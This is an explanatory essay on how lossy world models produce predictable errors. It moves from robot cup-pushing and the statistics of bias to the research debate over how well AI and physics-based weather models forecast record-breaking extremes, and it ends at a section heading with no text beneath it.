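# Whether AI systems that rely on lossy world models make systematically predictable errors

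## What a world model leaves out and what makes an error predictable

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and, if there is an agent, the agent's action. Weather services use such models to forecast storms, and roboticists use them to let a machine try out movements before it makes them. The idea predates machine learning, and *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work on it by the psychologist Kenneth Craik from 1943. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber did much to make it popular when they showed in 2018 that an agent can learn a task inside a simulation generated by a neural network and then use the skill in the actual task (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026).

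Every practical world model leaves something out, so every one is sometimes wrong. It is less obvious whether the errors follow predictable patterns, and whether an agent that plans with the model tends to end up in situations the model gets wrong.

Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup across a table to a marked spot. The *state* is everything about the scene at a given moment that affects what happens next. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) includes in a robot's state the positions of objects, their contacts and velocities, the forces on them, and properties such as friction, mass and stiffness. An *action* is one movement of the gripper. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as pushing towards the spot and slowing down near it. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, such as the negative of the cup's distance from the spot.

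In a *rollout*, the model's output is fed back in as its next input. The model predicts a new position from the cup's position and a first push, then another from that new position and a second push, and so on. A *planner* is a procedure that searches for actions or policies that score well according to the model. It might roll out a thousand sequences of pushes, add up the predicted rewards of each (usually discounting later ones), and send the best sequence to the arm.

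A *surrogate* is a learned model that people use in place of a slower or more expensive simulation or experiment. If a detailed physics simulation took an hour for each push, engineers could train a neural network on its results and query the network instead. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats such a learned simulator as a world model that one can roll out repeatedly. Some surrogates don't predict a next state by themselves. For example, a network might estimate only the energy of an arrangement of atoms, which a simulation can then use to compute how the atoms move.

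Leaving things out of a world model doesn't always make its predictions worse. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, observe that a simulated world for testing a simple robot doesn't need to include the planet's quantum dynamics. It needs the variables that matter for the robot's actions, in enough detail to simulate how they change. A model is *lossy* when it discards information that would change some prediction. A model of the pushed cup is lossy if it omits the water inside, but not if it omits only the colour of the glaze.

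### Four ways of losing information

Coarse resolution is the most familiar kind of loss. Ha and Schmidhuber's model compressed each image of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers, and any such compression maps some distinct scenes to the same description. A cup about to fall off a table may get the same description as one a millimetre further from the edge. An agent that uses only the coarse description may also be unable to detect the loss. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) constructs a case in which two underlying states share one label, and every transition into the pair lands on either with probability one half. An agent that works only with labels has the same information in both states and so chooses its action in the same way. The labels it records then follow an exact probabilistic law of their own and fit the faulty description perfectly, so the fault can be detected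 only from the underlying states, however much label data the agent gathers.

Sharper images would not help with a variable that the sensors never register. *IMPULSE* (2026) gives the example of T-shaped blocks that look alike but move differently under the same push, because they can differ in how far their weight sits from the centre, how much they bounce or how hard they grip the table. A few test pushes can reveal these differences, but a single picture cannot. A model can also lack a whole mechanism. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that physics engines, the programs that compute motion and contact, can leave out wind, the heating of water or the curing of glue.

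A third kind of loss concerns conditions absent from the data. A model may have an input for mass but no training examples with heavy cups. *LaWM* (2026) trained a world model to learn physics from video, using objects of 0.1 to 0.6 kg and friction coefficients of 0.2 to 0.8, then tested it on heavier objects and rougher surfaces. Planning success on object pushing fell from 31.7% to 23.3%. On a related task with T-shaped blocks it rose from 34.2% to 39.2%, so leaving the *training range*, the conditions that the training data cover, does not always make results worse.

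Training data can also leave out a kind of outcome, such as failure. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, adapted a video world model to a robot's cup-moving task using only successful demonstrations. They then gave it 71 action sequences that had failed on the real robot. For 65 of them, the model predicted an ending closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. Their measure compares compressed images and somewhat overstates the effect. On a separate set of 15 failures, it classed 13 predictions as successes, while human raters classed 8 that way. Even by the human count, more than half of the predictions were wrong in the same direction, showing success where the robot had failed.

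Finally, a model can have every relevant input and still lose information in its output, because its training loss (the penalty that training tries to make small) measures only an average. Suppose a push makes the cup either slide 10 cm or tip over on the spot, with equal chances. A model that must predict one distance, and is penalized by the square of its error, does best by answering 5 cm, which never happens. Zidan and colleagues note that models that predict a single future may blur together uncertain ones in this way. One consequence is that predictions are less extreme than the actual outcomes.

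### Random and systematic error

The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement science, divides measurement error into two parts. Systematic error "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" over repeated measurements. Random error varies unpredictably, and its average is generally taken as zero.

For a world model, a class of cases takes the place of repeated measurements, for example all pushes of heavy cups. Let the error be the outcome minus the prediction, so that a positive error means the model predicted too little. The *bias* over the class is the average error, the *variance* is the average squared deviation from that average, and

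mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose one model's predictions are 2 cm too high on half the pushes and 2 cm too low on the other half, while another's are 2 cm too low every time. Both have a mean squared error of 4 cm², so that figure alone doesn't show whether the error is all variance, as in the first model, or all bias, as in the second. Machine-learning texts also use "variance" for how much a trained model would change if its engineers had drawn a different training sample. Those deviations average out across many samples, but the robot has only one trained model, in which they are as fixed as any other bias.

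A model's average error depends on the class of cases it is measured over. If the model is 3 cm too high on heavy cups and 3 cm too low on light ones, and the two are equally common, its overall bias is zero. A *systematic error* is therefore one whose average is not zero over some class of cases that can be described without knowing the outcomes. Without that last condition, every imperfect model would make systematic errors, because the class could be one such as "pushes that went farther than predicted."

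Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, turn the idea into a formal requirement. Given a collection of test functions *c* and a small tolerance α, a predictor *f* of outcomes *y* passes if

E[*c*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) − *y*(*x*))] ≤ α

for every *c* in the collection, where E stands for the average over cases *x*. Let *c* equal 1 for heavy cups and 0 otherwise, and the condition limits overprediction on heavy cups. The same function with a minus sign limits underprediction. To find violations, Kim and colleagues train a second, simpler model to predict the errors of the first. They had classifiers of people in mind, such as commercial face-recognition systems that identified gender with about 90% accuracy overall while accuracy differed between groups by as much as 34%. They also explain why the collection of tests has to stay limited: to pass every conceivable test, a predictor would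 have to learn the outcome exactly, which no small sample allows. A claim that a model has no systematic error thus always rests on some list of classes that somebody checked.

### What the best prediction still misses

Under squared error the best prediction has a simple form. Write X for everything the model uses and Y for the outcome. The best prediction is the *conditional mean*, E[Y | X], the average of all outcomes still possible given X. Its error averages zero for each value of X, since

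E[Y − E[Y | X] | X] = E[Y | X] − E[Y | X] = 0.

The error still averages zero when multiplied by any function of X. If it did correlate with some input, adding a suitable multiple of that input to the prediction would improve it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) builds on the same logic and proposes that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors.

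Economists use this property to check forecasters. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) describe the standard test in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*. It multiplies each error by variables the forecaster knew at the time and checks whether the average differs from zero by more than chance allows. They warn that the result may depend on which variables are used. The test also assumes that the forecaster meant to report a mean. Nearly 4,000 survey answers about future income were inconsistent with people reporting their mean or median expectation, but consistent with their reporting the most likely value. Someone who reports the most likely value can show a steady bias when the test treats their forecast as a mean.

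The guarantee applies only to the best possible prediction, on cases drawn the same way as the training cases. A real network trained on limited data can make errors that are predictable even from its own inputs. The guarantee does not rule out predicting errors from information outside X, even for the best possible prediction.

For example, suppose the outcome is A + B, where one fair coin sets A to +1 or −1 and another does the same for B. The model's only input is A. Since B averages zero, the best prediction is A.

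| A | B | Outcome | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The error is exactly B, which is a coin flip to anyone who knows only A, so no adjustment based on A can reduce it. Anyone who can observe B knows the error before the outcome arrives. The model keeps no information about B, but it has no bias over any class defined in terms of A.

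Now suppose the second coin changes so that B is +1 in 90% of cases. Its average becomes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the unchanged model underpredicts by 0.8 on average. The mean squared error stays at 1, because B² is always 1, but it was all variance before and is now 0.64 squared bias and 0.36 variance. An engineer who monitored only the mean squared error would miss this change. Adding 0.8 to every prediction would remove the bias and reduce the mean squared error to 0.36.

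Different training data produces a subtler error. Suppose B had matched A in 90% of the training cases. The best prediction would have been 1.8 × A, because A also helped predict B. If the two coins later become independent, the model overpredicts by 0.8 on average when A is +1 and underpredicts by 0.8 on average when A is −1. The overall average error is zero, so the bias shows only when someone groups the cases by A.

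In *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, Ma and Rodriguez (2018) analysed experiments in which a robot arm gave a block 2,000 identical pushes on each of four surfaces. Roboticists usually describe a push relative to the block, which leaves out the direction the block faced on the table. Described this way, the block's paths vary widely, and some researchers had modelled the variation as random. Much of it came from the omitted direction, because friction depended on which way the block slid. When Ma and Rodriguez used the block's initial orientation to predict its motion, the typical error in one component of its displacement fell from 11.39 to 1.56 mm on polyurethane and from 8.57 to 3.39 mm on plywood. They seem to have tested their fitted curves on the same pushes they fitted them to, which makes the errors look smaller, though not by much with so many pushes. On ABS plastic,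 the error in the block's rotation fell only from 3.21 to 2.99 degrees, which they suspect was due to surface wear.

After each push, the arm dragged the block back by an off-centre ring. Repeated pushing and dragging turned the block towards a few orientations, mostly around 100 degrees on plywood. A model that ignores orientation would learn the average outcome for those starting orientations, so its predictions would be systematically off for a block that starts facing another way, as with the changed coin.

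### Three senses of "predictable"

A *predictable error* is one whose direction or size someone could state before the outcome is known. The toy example shows why the definition must also specify who is predicting and what information they have.

A model's design is sometimes enough to predict its errors. *Model-Based Adaptive Precision Control for Tabletop Planar Pushing Under Uncertain Dynamics* (2025) describes a pushing model that has no input for the pusher's speed, and warns that it is unlikely to generalize to fast pushes, in which inertia matters. A cup pushed quickly keeps sliding after contact ends, so a model of slow pushing will tend to underestimate how far it travels. However, Zou (2026) observes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that operating assumptions and bounds on uncertainty frequently remain outside the model, where a planner cannot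 use them.

Other errors can be detected only at run time, from the input. For example, a scale under the cup may read 0.9 kg when the training data stopped at 0.6 kg, or several models trained side by side may predict different final positions for the cup. Such signals tend to indicate that the error may be large, but not its direction. Some inputs also contain no sign of the problem, such as a photograph of one of the identical-looking blocks, which doesn't show the block's friction.

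An error can also be predictable because of how a planner uses the model's predictions. Even if the model's errors average zero over all possible pushes, a planner that picks the push with the highest predicted score will tend to pick one that the model overrates. We can therefore expect the chosen push to score lower than predicted without knowing where the model is wrong.

### Chaos and a wrong constant

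Chaotic systems test these definitions because their errors can have an exact cause and still be impossible to foresee. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole part, and repeats. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left. If an instrument measures the starting value to 20 binary digits, about one part in a million, 20 steps delete every measured digit. The rule is still known exactly, but if the unmeasured digits behave like coin flips, the best forecast is now one half, and the error can be anything between −0.5 and +0.5.

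This model loses information because its resolution is coarse, but it has no bias over any class of cases that the instrument can distinguish. Someone using that instrument can predict the error's typical size, about 0.29, but not its direction, which is enough for an error bar but not for a correction. Someone with a 30-digit instrument could still forecast the twentieth step to within a thousandth, so even here, predictability depends on the observer's instrument.

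Christiano and colleagues give an example without dynamics. Arithmetic fixes the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120, which add up to 78. A person who has not calculated them can do no better than guess an average of 4.5 per digit, or 90 in total, and cannot tell that this is too high.

Conversely, a model can make systematic errors without discarding anything if one of its constants is wrong. For example, a model of a sliding cup might include every relevant variable but use a friction coefficient of 0.3 when the true value is 0.4. A cup released at speed *v* slides a distance *v*²/(2μ*g*), where μ is the friction coefficient and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, the model predicts 17.0 cm, but the cup stops after 12.8 cm. The predicted distance is a third too long at every speed.

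Under the JCGM's definition, the cause of a systematic error may be unknown, as it would be here to anyone who trusted the 0.3. One careful slide reveals the cause, and correcting the constant removes the whole error. But with the two coins, the 0.36 of variance remains until the model takes B as an input, no matter how many outcomes an engineer records.

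## Forecasts that average over possible outcomes

The atmosphere is chaotic, so several futures remain possible even after the best measurements. A *deterministic* model gives a single number for each place and time, and its training determines how that number summarizes the possible futures.

Most deterministic AI weather models learn by minimizing squared error, for which the best answer is the conditional mean. To see why, suppose that, given everything a model uses, the outcome *Y* has mean *m* and variance *v*. If the model answers *a*, its expected squared error is

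E[(*Y* − *a*)²] = *v* + (*m* − *a*)²,

because the cross term, 2(*m* − *a*) · E[*Y* − *m*], is zero. The answer has no effect on *v*, so the error is smallest when *a* = *m*.

On a weather map, this averaging flattens the peaks. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 30 metres per second to one of three neighbouring grid cells and 10 to the other two, with each cell equally likely to be hit. The conditional mean is 16.7 metres per second in all three cells, which is not a possible outcome. Its mean squared error is 89. A forecaster who picks one cell at random and puts the full storm there produces a realistic map, but a wrong guess creates errors in two cells, the one the storm hits and the one where the map puts it. The mean squared error is then 178 on average, so training on squared error favours the flat map.

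The same holds over time. The variance of the weather splits into two parts,

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | X]) + E[Var(*Y* | X)],

where the first part is the variance of the ideal forecast and the second is the uncertainty that remains. Ideal mean forecasts therefore vary less than the weather does. Further ahead, the remaining uncertainty takes up more of the total, and the forecast moves towards the average for the season.

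### Record heat, cold and wind in 2020

Muted peaks matter most when the weather is extreme. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a single high-resolution run of the physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models were all trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model.

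Zhang and colleagues defined a record as a value more extreme than any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica. The number of independent events is much smaller, because one heatwave covers many cells and lasts for days, so it can account for many records.

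Across all cases in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, although Pangu-Weather did not for temperature. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, while HRES's errors stayed nearly constant for cold records and grew only mildly for heat and wind records. The pattern held across climate zones and seasons, and it also appeared in 2018. The 2018 result is a useful check because the GraphCast version used for 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, which may have included some values above the 1979–2017 records.

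Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They took the linear growth as a sign of an "implicit cap" near the most extreme value in the training data, a limit that physical equations don't have. In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke said that neural networks "struggle to reliably extrapolate beyond their training domain". Warnings might therefore come too late or not at all.

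Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training on squared error pushes models toward the mean and smooths out features such as sharp wind peaks. They nevertheless expected probabilistic AI models, which predict a range of outcomes, to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because they learn from the same historical data, but they had not yet tested this. In a May 2026 talk, they described their evaluation of probabilistic models as ongoing.

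### What selecting extremes does to a perfect forecast

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in October 2026 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, as did Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues in *Beyond the record*. Both groups pointed out that even a perfect forecast of the mean will underpredict extremes if it is evaluated only on cases that turned out to be extreme.

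For example, suppose the outcome is *X* = *M* + *e*, where *M* is the part a forecaster can foresee and *e* is the part nobody can. *M* and *e* are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). A perfect forecast of the mean is *M*. When the forecast is 2, the outcomes average 2, so the forecast has no bias given *M*.

When the outcome is 4, *M* and *e* each contribute 2 on average because they have the same distribution, so the forecast is 2 too low on average. For an outcome of *x*, the forecast averages *x*/2, so the underprediction grows in proportion to *x*, even though nothing caps the forecast. The forecast also exceeds high thresholds too rarely. The outcome exceeds 4 about once in 430 cases, but *M* does so only about once in 32,000.

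Van Velthoven and colleagues prove a more general version. When only outcomes above a threshold are kept, an ideal forecast of the mean is too low for them on average, because it also takes into account the lower outcomes that were discarded. Raising the threshold never reduces this average shortfall.

Under the definition given earlier, this shortfall is not a systematic error, because "days on which a record fell" is a class that nobody can identify without knowing the outcomes. Nor can anyone remove it by raising the forecasts. Doubling *M* would correct the average error at *X* = 4, but at the expense of accuracy on ordinary days:

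| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Average shortfall when *X* = 4 | Mean squared error when *X* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M*, the ideal mean | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 2*M*, an exaggerated forecast | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *M* + *e*′, one random possible outcome | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |

A test that scored forecasts only on extreme outcomes would rank the exaggerated forecast first. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*, because such a test gives forecasters an incentive to predict disasters more often than they expect them.

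In the table's last row, a random possible outcome does no better on extremes than the mean, because its fresh noise *e*′ is as likely to lower the forecast as to raise it. This affects how we interpret HRES. Wessel and colleagues argue that selecting records favours HRES because it follows one possible course of the weather and so does not shrink towards the mean. In their 2022 data, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of physics-based runs from slightly different starting states, in more than 80% of heat records. But the table implies that a single run does better on records only if it has some other advantage, such as better information about the coming weather, exaggerated variability, or reference data that suit it.

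The size of the selection effect also depends on how much of the weather is unforeseeable. If *e* has variance *s*², the average shortfall at *X* = *x* is *x* · *s*²/(1 + *s*²), which is half of *x* when *s*² is 1 but only 9% of *x* when *s*² is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues plotted the linear growth for forecasts two days ahead, when much of the weather is still foreseeable, so the effect there may be much weaker than in the example. Because of the selection effect, growing underprediction does not prove that there is a cap, though there could still be one.

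To avoid this dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that selected cases by forecast. In the example, this removes the bias, because outcomes average 4 when *M* is 4. It could also reveal a real cap. If a model never forecast above 2, the outcomes in the cases where it forecast 2 would average about 2.4. The check used cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast forecast a record. HRES again had smaller errors, although the sample was much smaller. It did so even though engineers had fine-tuned this version of GraphCast on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. Selection on outcomes therefore can't fully explain HRES's lead. However, the check compared the size of the errors, which can differ for many reasons besides a cap, and it left out every record that either model failed to forecast.

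### Rankings that depend on the reference data

No one measures the average temperature of every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against reconstructions such as ERA5 and HRES-fc0. HRES-fc0 is the starting state of each HRES forecast, and it comes from a newer and more detailed version of ECMWF's system than ERA5 does. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against HRES-fc0. They also compared HRES with operational versions of two AI models using HRES-fc0 for all three, and HRES still scored best.

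Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the deterministic comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. They kept the forecasts and the selected records the same and changed only the data used to measure the errors. These are the typical (root mean square) errors two days ahead, on records that ERA5 identified:

| Records | Errors measured against | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 K | 1.42 K |
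| Heat | HRES-fc0 | 0.87 K | 1.40 K |
| Cold | ERA5 | 2.51 K | 2.00 K |
| Cold | HRES-fc0 | 1.25 K | 1.69 K |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 m/s | 1.59 m/s |
| Wind | HRES-fc0 | 1.16 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For temperature, whether GraphCast or HRES has the lower error depends on the reference dataset. In the 1,716 cases where both forecast a heat record, GraphCast's error was 1.07 K and HRES's was 1.31 K when measured against ERA5, but 1.09 K and 0.90 K when measured against HRES-fc0. The ranking also reverses over ordinary days, so the reversal is not specific to extremes. This dependence on the reference weakens the evidence from Zhang and colleagues' check, which used HRES-fc0, although the repeat used a version of GraphCast that starts from ERA5.

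The wind results are less favourable to the AI models. HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records, regardless of which dataset was used to select the records and which was used to measure the errors. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues selected wind records that both models had forecast, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5 and mixed results against HRES-fc0.

Averaging seems to partly explain how many wind records each model forecast. Two days ahead, HRES forecast 4,438 wind records and FuXi 1,096. At ten days, HRES forecast 4,681 and FuXi only 38, as one would expect if FuXi's forecasts flatten when uncertainty grows. Over the same range of lead times, GraphCast's count fell from 1,210 to 681, but Pangu-Weather's rose slightly, from 1,344 to 1,452, so models trained in similar ways do not all flatten equally.

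### Scoring probabilities of a record

A forecast of the mean can stay below the record even when a new record is quite likely. To find out whether a model's forecasts reflect that risk, researchers need its probabilities and a way to score them that doesn't reward exaggeration. A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe.

The *Brier score* is an example. If a forecast gives an event probability *p*, the score is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. When the true chance is *q*, the expected score is

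*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

which is lowest at *p* = *q*. Suppose a record has a 10% chance. An honest forecast expects a score of 0.09 and a forecast of 50% expects 0.25. On just the days when the record falls, the honest forecast scores 0.81 and the exaggerated one still scores 0.25. The score is thus proper only if the average includes the days without a record. *Brier skill* is the percentage by which one system's average score improves on another's.

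The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) also scores the size of an event, by adding up Brier scores over every possible threshold. A *threshold-weighted* version includes only thresholds beyond a chosen level, such as the old record.

Wessel and colleagues used these scores to test forecasts of heat over land in 2022, from half a day to five days ahead. They compared ECMWF's physics-based 50-member ensemble with two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. They scored the forecasts mainly against HRES-fc0, and counted a value as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5 for the same cell, month and hour. Three days ahead, the Brier skill for records relative to the physics-based ensemble was 24% for WeatherNext 2 and 21% for WeatherGen. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based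 ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. In Brussels, the AI models' early forecasts were too hot.

### Correcting the physics-based ensemble

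Weather services usually adjust an ensemble's forecasts based on its past errors before issuing them, which is called *statistical post-processing*. Wessel and colleagues did this with a standard method that turns the ensemble into a normal distribution. The distribution's mean is a linear function of the ensemble mean plus a seasonal term, and its variance is a linear function of the ensemble's variance. They fitted the coefficients for each grid cell and lead time on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, then applied them to forecasts from 2022.

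This adjustment uses no new physics or neural network, but it cut the share of records above every member to 9–16%, about the same as WeatherNext 2. Most of the raw ensemble's deficit on that measure therefore came from forecasts that were too narrow, mainly on the warm side, which a regression can correct.

The share of records that fell above every member is calculated only from cases where a record occurred, so an ensemble can score well by being too wide. The corrected ensemble was too wide at the hot end, where records occurred only 0.72 times as often as its probabilities implied, compared with 1.48 times for the raw ensemble and about 0.97 times for WeatherNext 2. The Brier score penalizes those false alarms, and the corrected ensemble's skill on that score was 14%, well below that of either AI model.

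The figure of 0.97 is also evidence against a hard cap, because a model that could not go beyond the old local record would give every new record a probability of zero. However, WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021, while the old records in this test came from 1979 to 2017, so some of the 2022 records may have been within the range of values it had trained on.

Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 had a Brier skill for records of 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. But at the stations, 50–52% of records were higher than every member of the AI ensembles had forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses may occur because a station measures the temperature at one spot, while the forecasts give the average over a grid cell.

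The choice of reference dataset mattered here too. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases for 2022 and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records than both operational AI models at 72 hours. In 2020, however, an earlier GenCast trained on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 and came last against HRES-fc0. Wessel and colleagues conclude that AI models inherit the biases of their training data. Such errors can be predicted by comparing the two datasets in advance. For example, HRES-fc0 is cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics, so a model that reproduces HRES-fc0 will tend to be too cool there when judged against ERA5.

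### Further beyond the record

If AI models have trouble extrapolating, their performance should get worse as the threshold moves further past the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested this on forecasts of heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, made two to ten days ahead. They took records from 1979–2021, and no model in the test had trained on later years. They raised the threshold in steps, measured in standard deviations of each location's monthly extremes. The AI ensembles were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a reduced version of GenCast.

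For heat two days ahead, with ERA5 as the reference, all four AI models had better threshold-weighted scores than the physics-based ensemble. Their advantage grew from 18–34% at the old record to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. A cap would suggest a shrinking advantage, but much of the growth came from the physics-based ensemble's poor forecasts. At the higher threshold, its probabilities implied 8.3 times as many heat records as occurred, and the AI models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases passed that threshold, and three of the four AI models scored worse on them than the physics-based ensemble did. Part of the advantage may also come from using ERA5 to define the thresholds, since most of the AI models learned ERA5's climate and the physics-based ensemble has a slightly different one.

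The cold results are better evidence that AI models can forecast extremes that do occur. All four AI models had smaller threshold-weighted errors than the physics-based ensemble on the 203 cases two standard deviations beyond the old record. WeatherNext 2's average error was 0.38 K, about half the ensemble's 0.74 K.

Wind was again the weakest variable. Two days ahead and at the old record, three of the models beat the physics-based ensemble by 16–19%, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were also worse than the ensemble, by nearly 5% each, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better. In that second case, WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied more than five times as many wind records as occurred, so a cap cannot explain its worse forecasts.

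### Information in a muted forecast

A deterministic forecast can be too flat and still be informative. If a model forecasts 35 °C whenever 38 °C is likely, a user who knows its history can treat 35 °C as a warning. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information each model provides. For each grid cell and lead time, they took the 702 forecasts of 2020 and replaced every forecast value with a distribution of outcomes. They chose the distributions that give the best possible CRPS, provided that a higher forecast never gets a lower distribution. They treated HRES and the AI models the same way, so raw values that are too flat no longer worsen a model's score.

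After this recalibration, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records of pressure, temperature, wind and rain at every lead time from one to ten days, with ERA5 as the reference. Its forecasts therefore carried more information about which days would be extreme, even if the raw numbers were too mild.

Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions to the same 2020 outcomes on which they scored them, so their result is an upper limit on what recalibration could achieve. In real use, the method can assign probability only to values in its own fitting data. If those data belong to the archive that defines the record, every model gives a new record zero probability, so they all receive the same score. The method shows that the information is there, but it cannot by itself forecast an unprecedented value.

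In parallel work with Zhang, Biegert and colleagues compared HRES with operational versions of three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora. All four started from the same data and were scored against the same reference for 2022. Selecting cases by observed records favoured HRES. After recalibration, HRES was still the best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead at longer ones. The researchers attribute the differences in ranking mainly to miscalibration, meaning correctable errors in the forecast values, and less to differences in how well the models distinguish extreme days from ordinary ones. The remaining short-range lead suggests that HRES has some extra information in the first few days, at least when ECMWF's own analysis is the reference.

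### Local records and unfamiliar weather

If a weather model was trained to minimize squared error, that fact alone is enough to predict that its forecasts will vary less than the weather and cross record thresholds too rarely. More historical data would prevent this only if it also made the weather easier to predict. WeatherNext 2 was trained on similar data but with a probabilistic score, and the total probability it assigned to heat records was about right, so the data alone can't explain why the deterministic models forecast too few. The training objective explains at least part of the shortage, but how much is unknown because the models also differ in design, training years and starting data.

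These tests do not show how well AI models extrapolate to weather unlike anything in their training data, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on that ability. A local record is a weak test, because a temperature of 40 °C was new to Britain in 2022 but not to a model trained on the whole globe. Similarly, GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the rain resembled past extremes elsewhere. Weather can also be unfamiliar without breaking any record. A stricter test is to remove a whole kind of event from the training data, as researchers have done with tropical cyclones, and see whether the retrained model can still predict it.

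## Conditions missing from the training data

*Interpolation* means predicting a case that lies between known cases, and *extrapolation* means predicting one that lies beyond them. For a single variable, the boundary is clear. If engineers trained a pushing model on cups of 0.1 to 0.6 kg, a 0.4 kg cup requires interpolation and a 0.9 kg cup requires extrapolation.

Errors are harder to predict when a model extrapolates, because rules that fit the training data equally well can give different predictions elsewhere. For example, the force that pulls a pendulum back is proportional to the sine of its angle. Up to 17 degrees, the sine differs from the angle itself (in radians) by at most about 1.5%, so a model trained on small swings could learn a straight line that fits the data almost perfectly. That line would overestimate the force by 57% at 90 degrees. Someone with only rough measurements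 of small swings could not predict the direction of this error, though a physicist could.

A state with many variables can be missing from the training data even when each variable is within its training range. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The training data of GraphCast and FuXi included southerly winds and humidity this high around Dubai, but not in this combination. Together they carried more moisture northwards than on any training day, and the 12-hour rainfall of 60 mm was nearly twice the local training maximum of 33 mm.

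Nearly every state is new in some respect. The AI weather model FourCastNet describes the atmosphere with 20 variables on a grid of about a million points, so one state consists of about 20 million numbers and never recurs exactly. If 100 independent quantities each had a 1% chance per day of leaving their training range, at least one would do so on 63% of days. A useful definition of the training range therefore has to consider the whole state and its *dynamics*, meaning how its variables change one another over time.

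A model can make errors when conditions form new patterns, even if their values are close to those in the training data. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested an AI ocean model on a simulated climate of 6,000 years ago, in which sea-surface conditions formed new patterns but did not go far outside the training values. The model reproduced large-scale climate patterns and seasonal changes well but interactions in the ocean's interior poorly. Further training that improved its mean squared error in ordinary tests did not always improve its results on the simulated climate.

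The most direct way to study missing conditions is to leave them out of the training data on purpose. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from 2019 that used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly-shaped path. A neural network trained on the whole path reproduced it almost perfectly, but when the researchers left any part out of the training data, the network did very poorly on that part.

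### Training a weather model without strong cyclones

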